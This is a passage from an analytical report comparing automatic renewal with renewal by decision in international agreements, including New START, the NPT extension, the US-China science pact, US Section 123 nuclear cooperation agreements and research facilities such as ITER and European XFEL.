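That restraint also outlasted the treaty, at least briefly. On 11 February 2026, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was still respecting the central limits and would continue to as long as the United States did not exceed them. So for the first weeks, a rollover would have left about as many weapons deployed as the lapse did.

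A rollover would still have kept a few useful things. The United States would have remained legally bound by the limits and could have kept holding Russia to them. Both countries would have kept the duty not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification, and the commission for raising disputes. Most important, they could have resumed inspections by ending the suspension, without putting a new treaty through the Senate. Russia's conditions made an early resumption unlikely, but it would still have been easier than ratifying a new treaty, which was also unlikely.

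The withdrawal clause limits how much protection this would have given. Article XIV(3) allowed either party to end the treaty on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. FAS estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, while adding warheads across its submarine fleet would take many months. The notice period would therefore have delayed the bombers, but a government could have used it to do much of the preparation for the submarines. So at any given time, a five-year rollover would have guaranteed only about three more months of limits, though a party announcing its withdrawal would also have faced any political backlash.

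FAS also estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded every missile and bomber to its maximum, though it considers this highly unlikely. The two countries still had no replacement treaty in October 2026. That month Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called for urgent talks and described the absence of a treaty as extremely dangerous, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, a Vietnamese report that cites RT. In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization still regretted that nobody had taken up the offer to preserve the limits, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

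### START I and the late replacement

The parties let START I expire on 5 December 2009, although they could have extended it until 2014 with one decision and until 2019 with another. They signed New START four months later, on 8 April 2010.

The parties most likely chose not to extend START I because they wanted a different treaty. New START's preamble refers to a verification system "adapted, simplified, and made less costly" than the one in START I. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) also says that the new treaty was not simply an extension of the old one, although it kept many of the same conventions. A five-year extension would have preserved the arrangements that the parties were trying to replace.

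Under Article XVII of START I, a five-year extension would have ended as soon as a new agreement superseded the treaty. The parties could therefore have extended START I in 2009 and replaced it when New START entered into force in February 2011. Instead, neither treaty was in force for fourteen months. The 2002 Moscow Treaty still limited warhead numbers, but it had relied on START I for verification.

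This makes START I only partly a case of refusal. The governments seem to have declined to extend the treaty, but they were also late in replacing it. Automatic renewal would have covered the gap unless one government had insisted on ending the old inspections on time. The gap did little lasting harm because the two governments were getting on well enough to finish and ratify the new treaty. When New START expired in 2026, no successor was under negotiation.

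### A majority makes the NPT permanent

Unanimity is hard to reach in an agreement with many members, and the NPT's drafters avoided requiring it. Article X.2 required a conference, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. A majority of all the parties could make that decision, and it would bind the rest.

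The parties held the conference in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. The twenty-five years had ended on 5 March, but the parties treated the treaty as still in force. Article X.2 did not list ending the treaty among the conference's options, and it set no default if no option won a majority. This was therefore renewal by decision largely without the usual threat of expiry, and the dispute was over the length and terms of the extension.

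Many non-aligned states wanted the conference to decide by consensus. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, observers thought before the conference that the two most likely outcomes were an indefinite extension by majority vote or a rolling extension of 25 years at a time by consensus. Even some supporters of indefinite extension worried about winning by a vote, because a narrow majority could have legally bound everyone while leaving the losing side with little commitment to the treaty.

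The conference then failed to agree on how to hold a vote. Canada had been collecting signatures for an indefinite extension and had at least 90 by the third week, the minimum for a majority of the 179 parties. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who chaired the conference, got the parties to accept by consensus, without a vote, that a majority existed. The operative sentence, in the text from "The World and Japan" Database, extends the treaty indefinitely "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty" for doing so.

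The governments adopted the permanent extension on 11 May without a vote. They first adopted two other decisions, one on stronger reviews of the treaty and one on principles for non-proliferation and disarmament. The expiry of the first term had given states without nuclear weapons a rare chance to ask for something in return for their consent. Some of them later argued that the extension was conditional on the other two decisions. The nuclear powers had less reason to accept that argument once the treaty was permanent.

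The majority rule made it much harder for a few governments to hold up the extension. If all 179 parties had needed to agree, any one of them could have refused or demanded concessions. But the majority used its one decision to remove the expiry date, so the parties would never again face a scheduled decision on whether the treaty should continue. Any state that regretted this could still withdraw on its own.

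### The science agreement that kept lapsing

The US-China science agreement is a better test of repeated renewal, because its clause doesn't limit the number of extensions. For most of its history the two governments renewed it every five years without much trouble, but then they began to argue about intellectual property.

The first documented lapse came in 2017. A protocol in the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) records that the agreement "terminated on October 26, 2017". American and Chinese officials signed the protocol at the end of January 2018, extending the agreement for six months from 27 October. The backdating left no gap on paper, but nobody planning a joint project that December could know whether the two governments would revive the agreement.

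The dates after that are less clear. The six months from 27 October ended in late April 2018, but the next extending protocol in the catalogue of U.S. Department of State publications is dated 22 and 27 June. The Congressional Research Service dates the last extension before 2024 to 27 June and says it included amendments to address American concerns. But *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on China IPR, a blog about Chinese intellectual property law, dates the new intellectual property annex to September. The term that followed ended on 27 August 2023, which is not five years after either date, so the June protocol may have been another short extension.

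| End of term | Next protocol signed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | 30 and 31 January 2018 | About three months |
| Late April 2018 | 22 and 27 June 2018 | About two months, if there was no protocol in between |
| 27 August 2023 | 31 August 2023 | Four days |
| 27 August 2024 | 13 December 2024 | Three and a half months |

The four days in August 2023 come from a University of Wisconsin-Madison Libraries catalogue record, *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023). The governments were simply late, since both had decided to extend the agreement by six months for talks. They extended it by another six months in February 2024. When that extension ran out in August, they still had no agreed text and did not extend again, so the agreement lapsed during the negotiations.

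On 13 December 2024, the United States and China signed a five-year extension backdated to 27 August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). The new terms are much narrower, covering only basic research and excluding the development of critical and emerging technologies, according to McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024), written for the American Institute of Physics. The excluded technologies include artificial intelligence and quantum computing. China IPR adds that the revised agreement covers only cooperation between governments and has new provisions on managing data.

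The lapse did not necessarily stop every project. The 1979 text protects implementing accords from the end of the main agreement, and the Congressional Research Service estimates about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements. But the January 2018 protocol also had to extend accords that were "coterminous" with the main agreement, meaning that they ended when it did. A clause that protects projects from lapse works only if the project agreements aren't tied to the same expiry date.

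### Forced review and unwanted lapse

The science agreement gives the best case for renewal by decision. China was far behind the United States in science in 1979. By 2021 it was second in the world in research spending, and the United States had come to see the agreement as out of date, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. Each expiry opened the agreement's terms to negotiation. The talks in 2018 added rules on intellectual property, and those in 2024 removed the most sensitive technologies. Automatic renewal has failed to prompt this kind of revision in many old investment treaties.

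It is less clear that the review solved the problems that prompted it. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024), a history of the agreement's origins, argues that the agreement was never the source of concerns about joint research and that changing it would not remove them. Governments could leave the framework alone and set limits through export controls or targeted laws. This partly happened in earlier decades, when the United States changed its export restrictions while the agreement stayed the same.

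China IPR is also critical of the 2024 revision, arguing that it left old intellectual property disputes unresolved and that the Chinese translation uses a weaker legal term than "regulation", which could let low-level Chinese rules override the agreement's terms on ownership. It still concludes that a narrow agreement is better than none. The new protocol came more than fifteen months after the original expiry date. A deadline can make governments negotiate without making them negotiate well. In May 2026, *Shifting tech landscape*, from the Chinese state outlet ECNS, described cooperation continuing in areas such as public health and disaster prevention.

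For nuclear weapons, the case for forced review looks weaker. The Trump administration wanted terms that covered more Russian weapons and dealt with China's growing arsenal. Expiry freed it from the old treaty, but neither country accepted those terms, and China said the day after expiry that it would not join disarmament talks at that stage. A review is useful when the parties can agree on something better before the old terms expire, but otherwise they lose those terms before they have new ones.

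The damage from an unwanted lapse also depends on how easily the parties can undo it. Two officials could revive the science agreement with a signature and backdate the extension. Reviving an expired arms treaty requires ratification, and military planners can begin adding warheads in the meantime. Some agreements reduce this risk by scheduling the review years before they expire, as the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada does.

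Even routine renewals need staff. The United States has about 60 science and technology agreements with foreign partners. If all of them ran for five years and needed renewal by decision, officials would have to complete about twelve renewals a year. In April 2025 China IPR noted press reports that the State Department planned to close the office responsible for these agreements. FAS warns that budget cuts at the agencies that work on arms control have reduced the government's capacity to negotiate a successor to New START.

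## United States nuclear cooperation agreements under both rules

The effect of a renewal rule is easier to isolate among the 123 agreements than by comparing a missile treaty with a science agreement, which differ in many other ways. The United States negotiates all the 123 agreements under the same statute and for the same kind of trade, but some continue by default and others end unless the parties renew them.

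### How many agreements follow each rule

Kerr and Nikitin list 26 agreements in their September 2026 table. Eleven stay in force unless a party ends them, and the other fifteen expire unless the governments act first.

| At the end of the term | Partners | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal for fixed periods | Australia, Canada, Euratom, India, Morocco, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey, Vietnam | 9 |
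| Continues until a party terminates it | Japan | 1 |
| No end date | Taiwan | 1 |
| Extension by agreement of the parties | Argentina, Brazil | 2 |
| Talks on extension at least two years before expiry | Philippines, Singapore | 2 |
| No renewal terms | China, Indonesia, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Kazakhstan, Mexico, Norway, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom | 11 |

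Automatic renewal looks more common if one counts countries instead of agreements, because Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community, is a single partner with 27 member states. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* gives a total of 50 partner countries, besides Taiwan and the IAEA. Thirty-six of those countries have agreements that continue by default.

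The two lists differ on South Korea. Kerr and Nikitin give its agreement a 20-year term, ending in November 2035, with automatic five-year renewals after that. The U.S. Department of Energy gives an end date of November 2040 and mentions no renewals. The dates are five years apart, so the agreement may renew automatically once and then end, but that is only a guess.

Morocco's dates are also inconsistent. Kerr and Nikitin give a 30-year term starting in May 1981, which would have ended in 2011, but they put the expiry in May 2021. Either the first term was 40 years, or 2021 was the end of a second five-year renewal. Either way, the next deadline was May 2026. The agreement was still on the list that September, so it has presumably renewed automatically until 2031.

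### What happened when the terms ended

Since 2018, four partners with automatic renewal have reached the end of a term, and all four still had agreements in September 2026. Japan's initial thirty-year term ended in July 2018. Morocco reached its deadlines in 2021 and 2026. Turkey's initial fifteen-year term ended in June 2023, and its next exit date is June 2028. Euratom's initial thirty-year term ended in April 2026, and its next term lasts until April 2031.

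The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) points out that automatic renewal spares the governments from renegotiating an agreement or resubmitting it to Congress. If the Euratom agreement had ended by default, American companies would have lost the legal basis for new exports of reactors and fuel to 27 countries on 12 April, unless the United States and Euratom had a replacement in force by then.

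The automatic renewal of Japan's agreement also spared both governments an argument. The 1988 agreement had been controversial because it came with thirty years' advance consent for Japan to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing, which separates out plutonium. Congress did not block the agreement, and did not review it again when the first term ended.

The agreements with Egypt and South Africa ended by default. Egypt's had no renewal terms and was due to expire in December 2021, and South Africa's lapsed in 2022. Neither country appears in the Energy Department's list of July 2025 or in the table of September 2026. The United States and South Africa had drafted a replacement, which went to Congress in September 2022 but was still not in force four years later.

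After a lapse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, cannot approve new shipments of reactors or fuel. It can still license some other equipment if the buyer gives certain assurances. The Energy Department can also authorise companies to share technology and provide services under separate rules, Part 810. But it bases its list of pre-approved destinations mainly on which countries have 123 agreements, so a lapse may also slow these authorisations. The partner's duties on material already delivered continue, because the Atomic Energy Act requires permanent safeguards on it.

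The practical damage from having no agreement depends on how much the partner buys from the United States. South Africa had more to lose than Egypt because it already had a working nuclear power station in 2022, while Egypt had not yet built one. The effect may be small for a partner with other suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Vietnam Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* concluded in 2014 that having no agreement would probably make little difference to Vietnam's nuclear plans, since Russia and Japan were already going to build its first plants.

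The United States can also lose influence when an agreement lapses. *Statement Submitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (Moore, January 2014) lists Egypt's agreement as one of at least two through which the United States had prevented new enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment makes reactor fuel, but both processes can produce material for a bomb. After the agreement lapsed, the United States had less influence over what Egypt might build later.

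Automatic renewal would probably have kept the South African agreement in force, since the two governments still wanted to cooperate enough to draft a new one. It is harder to tell whether the Egyptian agreement lapsed by decision or by oversight.

### South Korea's two extra years

South Korea's 1972 agreement nearly lapsed. It had only weeks left when Moore, a former member of the committee's staff, wrote his statement. The two governments had not settled whether South Korea could enrich and reprocess material from the United States, so they agreed on a two-year extension, and Congress passed it. They signed a full replacement in June 2015, and it entered into force that November, a few months before the extension would have expired.

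The expiry gave South Korea a chance to bargain. Under the new agreement, it can enrich uranium to below 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two countries agrees, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The United States long opposed any use of this option, but President Trump dropped the objection in November 2025. The two governments are now negotiating over an enrichment programme. South Korea also gained automatic renewal, so it will not face the same deadline in 2035.

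For American officials, the episode is a fairly good argument for expiry dates. Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear cooperation in 1978, and according to Moore, the law plainly required the executive to renegotiate existing agreements to match. But the executive left its 1972 agreements with Taiwan and South Korea in place until 2014 and 2015 respectively. It renegotiated South Korea's only because the agreement was about to expire, which threatened to stop the trade in a way that the instruction in the 1978 law did not.

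Renewal by decision has usually worked for other partners too. Between 2014 and 2017, new agreements replaced the old ones with Taiwan, China and Norway, and the United States and the IAEA extended theirs to 2054. Thailand's case is less clear, because its first agreement dates from 1974 and its current one entered into force only in July 2025, probably after a gap. Renewal by decision has still failed at least twice in the past five years, while automatic renewal has not failed.

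### Why this is not a clean experiment

The United States did not assign these rules at random, and it may give automatic renewal to its closest partners, whose agreements would probably survive without it. Its agreements with Japan, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Turkey and Euratom continue by default. All five countries are US military allies, as are most of Euratom's members. Its agreements with China and Russia expire at the end of their terms.

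But the pattern has many exceptions. Britain and Norway belong to NATO, yet their agreements have no renewal terms. Vietnam is not an ally, and its agreement renews automatically. Britain was covered by Euratom's agreement, which renews automatically, until it left the EU and needed its own, which does not. South Korea moved to automatic renewal in 2015. Neither change seems to reflect a change in the country's relations with the United States.

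The amount of trade may matter more than the renewal rule. When a partner buys a lot of American equipment and fuel, both governments have good reasons to include automatic renewal in the agreement, or to finish a replacement on time if it has no such clause. Euratom and Japan would very likely have obtained new agreements if they had needed them. The rule probably makes the most difference for partners like South Africa, whose agreement is useful but rarely urgent for the US government.

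The table also omits failures, because it lists only agreements in force. The agreements with Egypt and South Africa are no longer on it, and any that had lapsed earlier would also be missing. Anyone who judged the two rules from the current list alone would count all 26 agreements as successes.

### Ninety days in Congress

Renewal by decision requires several steps from the executive branch that automatic renewal does not. The president has to send Congress any new agreement with a written determination that it will not create an unreasonable security risk. The State Department has to assess how the agreement meets nine conditions on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and add a classified annex.

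Congress then has 90 days of "continuous session" to review the agreement. The first 30 are for consultation with the foreign affairs committees, and the remaining 60 are for review by Congress as a whole. The count includes weekends but excludes days on which either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a resolution of both chambers. If Congress adjourns for the final time in its two-year term before the 90 days are complete, the count restarts from zero.

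This can take well over three months. President Obama submitted the Vietnam agreement on 8 May 2014, and the 90th day fell on 9 September, 124 calendar days later. An agreement that reaches Congress in the autumn before a new Congress takes office has very little room for delay. South Africa's replacement agreement was sent in early September 2022 and could not have completed the 90 days before December, and the new Congress met in January.

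A law for fiscal year 2020 bars the president from submitting the required assessment for a country that does not apply the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection rules. The president can lift this ban by sending Congress a report that justifies the agreement and waiting another 90 days. Countries that already had a 123 agreement on 19 June 2019 are exempt, which helps Argentina and Brazil as their agreements approach their end dates.

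Renewals are about to become more frequent. Argentina's agreement ends in October 2027, Ukraine's, Brazil's and Kazakhstan's end between late May and early November 2029, and Indonesia's ends in December 2031. The agreements with Switzerland, Turkey and Canada will also reach deadlines over this period, but they need no action to continue.

### Approval by silence

Congressional review has its own default, which is approval. An ordinary agreement can enter into force after the 90 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. A president who has just negotiated the agreement will almost certainly veto that resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

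An exception applies to agreements that the president exempts from one of the nine conditions. Congress must vote to approve these within 60 days, so they fail if it does nothing. None of the agreements in force was approved this way.

Congress therefore rarely has to act for an ordinary agreement to be renewed, whichever rule the agreement contains. An agreement that renews automatically does not go back to Congress, while renewal by decision sends Congress a new text that can take effect if it does nothing for 90 days. Most of the extra work of renewal by decision falls on the two governments' negotiators and the officials who prepare the documents.

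Congressional review may not produce much scrutiny, because Congress can complete it by doing nothing. Moore wrote that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had generally held no hearing on agreements of this kind, not even on Turkey's, and called the result "a process of neglect". He still valued renewals because they gave Congress an up-to-date account of a partner's nuclear programme. Otherwise, Congress receives little more than a few notifications once it has let an agreement through.

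Congress can also stop exports without letting an agreement expire. It approved China's 1985 agreement on condition that no exports could begin until the president certified that China would use them peacefully, then suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown. President Clinton gave the certification in January 1998, so the agreement produced no licensed exports for more than twelve years. Congress can do the same to an agreement that has renewed automatically, but it has to pass a new law.

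### Senators object to agreements without a second review

In January 2014, two agreements drew public attention to the issue because they might never return to Congress. The new agreement with Taiwan had no end date, though either side could terminate it on a year's notice, and the planned agreement with Vietnam would renew automatically after its first term.

Bob Corker of Tennessee, the committee's senior Republican, objected most strongly to Taiwan's term. In his *Opening Statement*, prepared for a hearing on 30 January, he warned that an unlimited duration bypassed any review after the first one and "should not become common practice". He also suggested changing the default so that an agreement would need a vote of approval unless the partner promised never to enrich or reprocess, a commitment known as the "gold standard".

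Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, gave the administration's answer on Taiwan in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Section 123* (2014). He said that the IAEA inspects Taiwan under a separate safeguards agreement, which lasts only as long as Taiwan's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. If the cooperation agreement ended, the IAEA could keep inspecting existing material but could not place new material or equipment under safeguards. All trade that required safeguards would then stop, including trade with other suppliers.

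Taiwan was also unusually dependent on the United States, which had supplied all its reactors and their fuel. An expiry date would therefore have threatened both Taiwan's electricity supply and the inspections that Congress cared about. This is a good reason to avoid an accidental lapse, but a long fixed term with a duty to begin talks several years before the end might have reduced the danger while still letting Congress review the agreement again.

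Countryman's defence of rolling terms was much less convincing. He called thirty years plus rolling five-year periods the "usual practice" in recent agreements, which explains why officials wrote Vietnam's clause that way but not why Congress should accept it. Moore found the case for an open-ended term much weaker for Vietnam than for Taiwan. He suspected that the State Department wanted open-ended terms more than either partner did, because it would not have to return to Congress. He still recommended approving the Taiwan agreement.

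At the hearing, Corker asked whether ten-year terms would help, since a partner might agree to give up enrichment for ten years but not forever. Daniel Poneman, the deputy secretary of energy, replied that the United States generally benefits from longer agreements because they keep its controls on the partner in place. But he agreed that a chance to revisit a promise after ten years could be a useful bargaining tool when Washington wanted a partner to give up more than the law required.

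Poneman's answer suggests setting different obligations for different lengths of time. The basic controls could last for decades, while a partner's extra concessions could come up for renewal sooner. A single renewal rule for the whole agreement makes this harder, because a partner that wants to revisit one promise can put the rest of the agreement at risk.

The nuclear industry worried about Corker's proposal for approval votes. Marvin Fertel, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, accepted that Congress might reject an agreement. He was more concerned about waiting for a vote while foreign competitors, often backed by their governments, made deals. Henry Sokolski, who runs a nonproliferation research group, proposed a fixed deadline for the vote. A deadline would limit the delay, but companies would still not know the result in advance.

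### The bill to limit agreements to thirty years

Robert Menendez, the committee's Democratic chairman, tried to get a second review without renegotiating any agreement. In May he introduced *S. J. Res. 36* (U.S. Senate, 2014), which would have approved the Vietnam agreement and limited what the United States could do under most new agreements after thirty years. The committee replaced his text with a stricter version in July.

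| | Menendez's text, May 2014 | Committee's text, July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops after thirty years | New export licences | All spending to implement the agreement |
| How it can continue | Congress passes a joint resolution in the final five years | The president certifies in the final five years that the partner has kept its promises and that the agreement still serves the United States, and Congress passes a joint resolution |
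| Longest extension | 30 years | 30 years |
| Exempt partners | NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Taiwan, the IAEA | Taiwan, the IAEA |
| Other exemption | Agreements in force by 1 August 2014 | Agreements in force by 1 August 2014 |

The first list of exemptions openly gave allies easier terms, and this kind of selection makes the two groups of agreements hard to compare. The committee then removed most of the exemptions. Under the committee's text, the later agreements with South Korea, Norway and Britain would all have needed a vote to continue beyond thirty years.

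Both versions would have covered Vietnam's agreement, because it did not enter into force until October 2014. In 2044 it would still have renewed automatically as an international agreement, but under the committee's text American officials could no longer have spent money on it unless Congress had voted to continue. Without that vote, the United States would have had an agreement in force that it could not carry out. An ordinary new agreement, by contrast, can take effect without a vote in Congress.

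The committee wanted this division of labour. A senior Senate staff member told *Arms Control Today* ("Vietnam Pact Nears End of Hill Review") that Congress's job was to set standards in law, not to change a negotiated agreement. This approach preserves the president's role in negotiations, but it leaves the partner exposed to an American default that the agreement does not mention.

Two senators wanted to go further. Corker proposed making the promise not to enrich or reprocess a tenth condition for an ordinary agreement. An agreement with a partner that refused would then have needed an approval vote. Edward Markey proposed cutting off funding to countries that took certain steps, including pursuing enrichment without permission in their agreements. The committee rejected Corker's amendment on a voice vote and Markey's by 11 votes to 5, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's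 *S.J. Res. 36, a Joint Resolution Relating to the Approval and Implementation* (2014).

The Senate passed the resolution, which would have required a decision at the thirty-year mark, on 31 July 2014. The House passed no equivalent, so the requirement did not take effect. Only two of the 90 review days remained when Congress left for its August recess, and the Vietnam agreement cleared the review in September without a vote to disapprove it.

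Daniel Lipman of the Nuclear Energy Institute told a House committee that July that his industry had "no quarrel" with a thirty-year limit, provided that renewal talks began early enough. His organisation had good reason to exaggerate the danger of a lapse, so his testimony is fairly strong evidence that companies fear late negotiations more than fixed terms. The clauses for the Philippines and Singapore follow the same logic.

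American practice has since moved towards what Menendez wanted, even without his bill. Of the 18 agreements in force that the United States had signed by May 2014, ten continue by default. Of the eight it has signed since, only the one with South Korea continues by default. The other seven are with China, Norway, Britain, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Perhaps officials wanted to avoid another quarrel with the Senate, or these partners preferred to negotiate afresh. The timing alone does not show which, but a distant relationship with the United States is a poor explanation for Norway and Britain.

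### The Saudi agreement now before Congress

The latest agreement, with Saudi Arabia, followed more than a decade of talks. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July 2026 and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a "decades-long" partnership but gives neither the length of the term nor a renewal rule.

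If the agreement follows recent practice, it will run for thirty years and then expire unless the governments conclude a new one. If it has rolling terms like Vietnam's, Congress may never review it again after the current review. The difference matters more than it did for Vietnam because this agreement opens a route to uranium enrichment in a country whose crown prince has said it would build a nuclear bomb if Iran did.

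Renewal of the Saudi agreement has received much less attention than enrichment. The agreement provides for a two-year joint study, after which Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing. The default at this stage is cautious, because enrichment requires a second decision. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Arms Control Association, if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could after ten years pursue its own programme or find another supplier. The details may be in one of two confidential side letters. If the report is right, the restraint on Saudi enrichment could end long before the agreement comes up for renewal.

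The administration has also dropped the demand that Saudi Arabia adopt the Additional Protocol, and it sent Congress the required report justifying this in November 2025. The two governments instead negotiated their own safeguards agreement, which gives IAEA inspectors extra access only to sites where the two countries cooperate. The IAEA's board must approve that agreement before any joint nuclear activity can begin.

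President Trump sent the Saudi agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. It is an ordinary agreement, so it needs no vote of approval. The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch and Jeanne Shaheen, said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. This one does not, but Congress can stop it only by passing a law. Congress could also let it proceed and attach conditions to exports, as it did with China.

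The day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such requirement.

If every day since 24 August counts, the 90 days end on 22 November 2026. By 7 October at most 44 days had passed, so the agreement could not yet enter into force unless Congress voted to approve it early. Long adjournments would push the date back. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about six weeks after 22 November. If the count is incomplete when this Congress adjourns for the last time, it starts again in the new Congress.

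## Renewal in jointly run research facilities and satellite networks

When a nuclear cooperation agreement lapses, new exports stop, but the partner's reactors keep running because its power companies own them. A laboratory jointly owned by several states lacks this protection because its founding agreement usually gives it the right to hold property, employ people and sign contracts. A lapse can therefore stop work that most members want to continue.

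An arms treaty is also easier to do without for a while than a joint organisation. After New START expired, Russia could keep observing the limits on its own. If an organisation's founding agreement expired, its members would have to settle who pays the staff, holds the licences and is responsible for safety.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has all of these needs. Its members are Euratom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Under its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), ITER can own property and obtain licences in its own name, and its director-general is responsible for getting the permits to build and run the reactor. Staff have contracts of up to five years, and an organisation that might close next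 December would struggle to fill such jobs.

Agreements to build a facility need even longer terms. Governments expected construction to take about eleven years for each of two X-ray facilities, the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble and the European XFEL near Hamburg. ESRF's first term lasted 19 years from signature, according to the *Convention concerning the construction and operation of a European Synchrotron Radiation Facility* (2014), a consolidated text of the 1988 treaty. The XFEL's first term is 17 years, according to the *Bekanntmachung des Übereinkommens über den Bau und Betrieb einer Europäischen Freie-Elektronen-Röntgenlaseranlage* (2014), published in Germany's law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt. If either facility had had the five-year terms of the US-China science agreement, its members would have had to vote twice on whether to continue it before construction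 was finished.

Governments rarely commit all the money for a joint research facility or satellite network far in advance, so they set up the organisation for a long or open-ended term and decide on its budgets and programmes separately.

| Organisation | Legal life | If nobody acts at the end of the term | When a member can leave | What members decide separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 35 years, plus up to ten more by unanimous vote | It ends | After the first ten years, at the end of the financial year after notice (not Euratom) | Total budget for each phase, annual budget |
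| ESRF | To the end of 2007, then indefinite | It continues | At the end of a three-year period, on three years' notice | Annual grants |
| European XFEL | To the end of 2026, then five-year periods | It continues | At the end of the first term or a five-year period, on three years' notice | Annual budgets, scientific direction |
| CERN | No end date | No term to end | At the end of the financial year after notice | Programmes and budgets |
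| International Space Station | No end date | No term to end | On one year's notice | Each partner's own operations and money |
| Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | Until a permanent agreement took effect | No term to end | On three months' notice | Contributions above the first 200 million dollars |

### ITER's unanimous vote

ITER is the only one of the six with renewal by decision. The parties signed its agreement in November 2006, according to *ITER parties sign agreement*, a report from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The agreement entered into force on 24 October 2007, so its 35-year term ends in October 2042. Article 24 reserves the last five years, or fewer if France agrees, for de-activating the reactor, so experiments would stop around October 2037.

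ITER's council must decide on an extension much earlier than its counterparts in the other agreements with renewal by decision. By October 2034, it must set up a special committee under the director-general. The committee has a year to report on the state of the reactor, the reasons for an extension, and the cost. The council then has until October 2036 to decide, and all seven members must agree. They can add no more than ten years in total, and the extension cannot change the nature of ITER's work or its cost-sharing framework.

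ITER will probably need the extra time. The schedule its managers presented in 2024 puts the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for fusion power, in 2039. Without an extension, de-activation would begin about two years before the experiments that ITER exists to carry out. If members agreed to the full ten-year extension and de-activation also moved back ten years, scientists would have about eight years for those experiments. A longer extension would need an amendment that all seven members ratify.

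This gives each member considerable bargaining power in 2036. The United States or Russia, for example, could withhold its vote until it got something in return, and the others would risk losing most of the value of a reactor they had already paid for. An objector would lose its own investment too, so the threat would be more believable from a member that had lost interest in fusion.

The early deadline at least makes a failed vote less damaging. If ITER's council cannot agree by October 2036, it still has six years to wind the project down, and Article 24 requires it to decide by then how to do so. The members could also try again, since the agreement does not expressly invalidate a late unanimous vote and they could amend it in any case.

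A short operating life would also leave ITER less time to fill its decommissioning fund. ITER has to build up the fund during operation and eventually hands it to France along with the reactor.

An annual budget is easier to approve than a renewal. The council needs unanimity for the total budget of each phase, but if consensus fails on an annual budget, it can adopt one by a vote weighted to reflect each member's contributions. A small contributor could therefore veto the extension in 2036 but probably could not block the 2037 budget alone.

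Leaving ITER is also quicker than leaving either X-ray facility. Since October 2017, every member except Euratom has been able to withdraw with one to two years' notice. But a member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, so withdrawing before construction is complete saves it little. A member that leaves during operation also owes its share of the decommissioning costs.

### Two X-ray facilities that continue by default

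The ESRF's first term ended on 31 December 2007, and the convention has stayed in force since. The XFEL's first term ends on 31 December 2026, and five-year periods follow. Both conventions require three years' notice and allow exits only on set dates, so a government that wants to leave must wait between three and six years at the ESRF and between three and eight at the XFEL. A government that decided in October 2026 to leave either one would remain a member until the end of 2031.

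These waits are longer than those in most of the agreements discussed so far. They give managers time to replace a departing member's money or to plan for a smaller facility. They also mean a government has to predict its research priorities years in advance, or keep paying for a machine it no longer wants.

The European XFEL convention's first automatic renewal is less than three months away. Any member that wanted to leave at the end of 2026 had to give notice by 31 December 2023. Even if one did, the convention stays in force for the others. The facility had twelve partner countries in November 2024, according to idw's *15 years of European XFEL* (2024).

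The XFEL convention renews automatically, but for each new five-year period the facility's scientific and technical direction must be reaffirmed, based on a review paper approved by its council. The text doesn't specify what happens if the council cannot approve one. Since the convention "shall remain in force" for successive periods, the facility would most likely stay open while its members argued about its purpose. That would still be better for staff and users than a closure nobody had chosen.

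Both conventions leave some of the funding to be settled later. The ESRF's governments promise annual grants to cover their shares of the cost. The XFEL's governments capped construction costs at 1,082 million euros in 2005 prices, but the contributions in the convention add up to only 1,036.2 million. They planned to start with a reduced version and look for the remaining money during construction. They also left the council to decide how to divide the operating costs, with a deadline of three years after construction began. If they had insisted on a complete budget first, they might not have started building in time to use most of the 17-year term.

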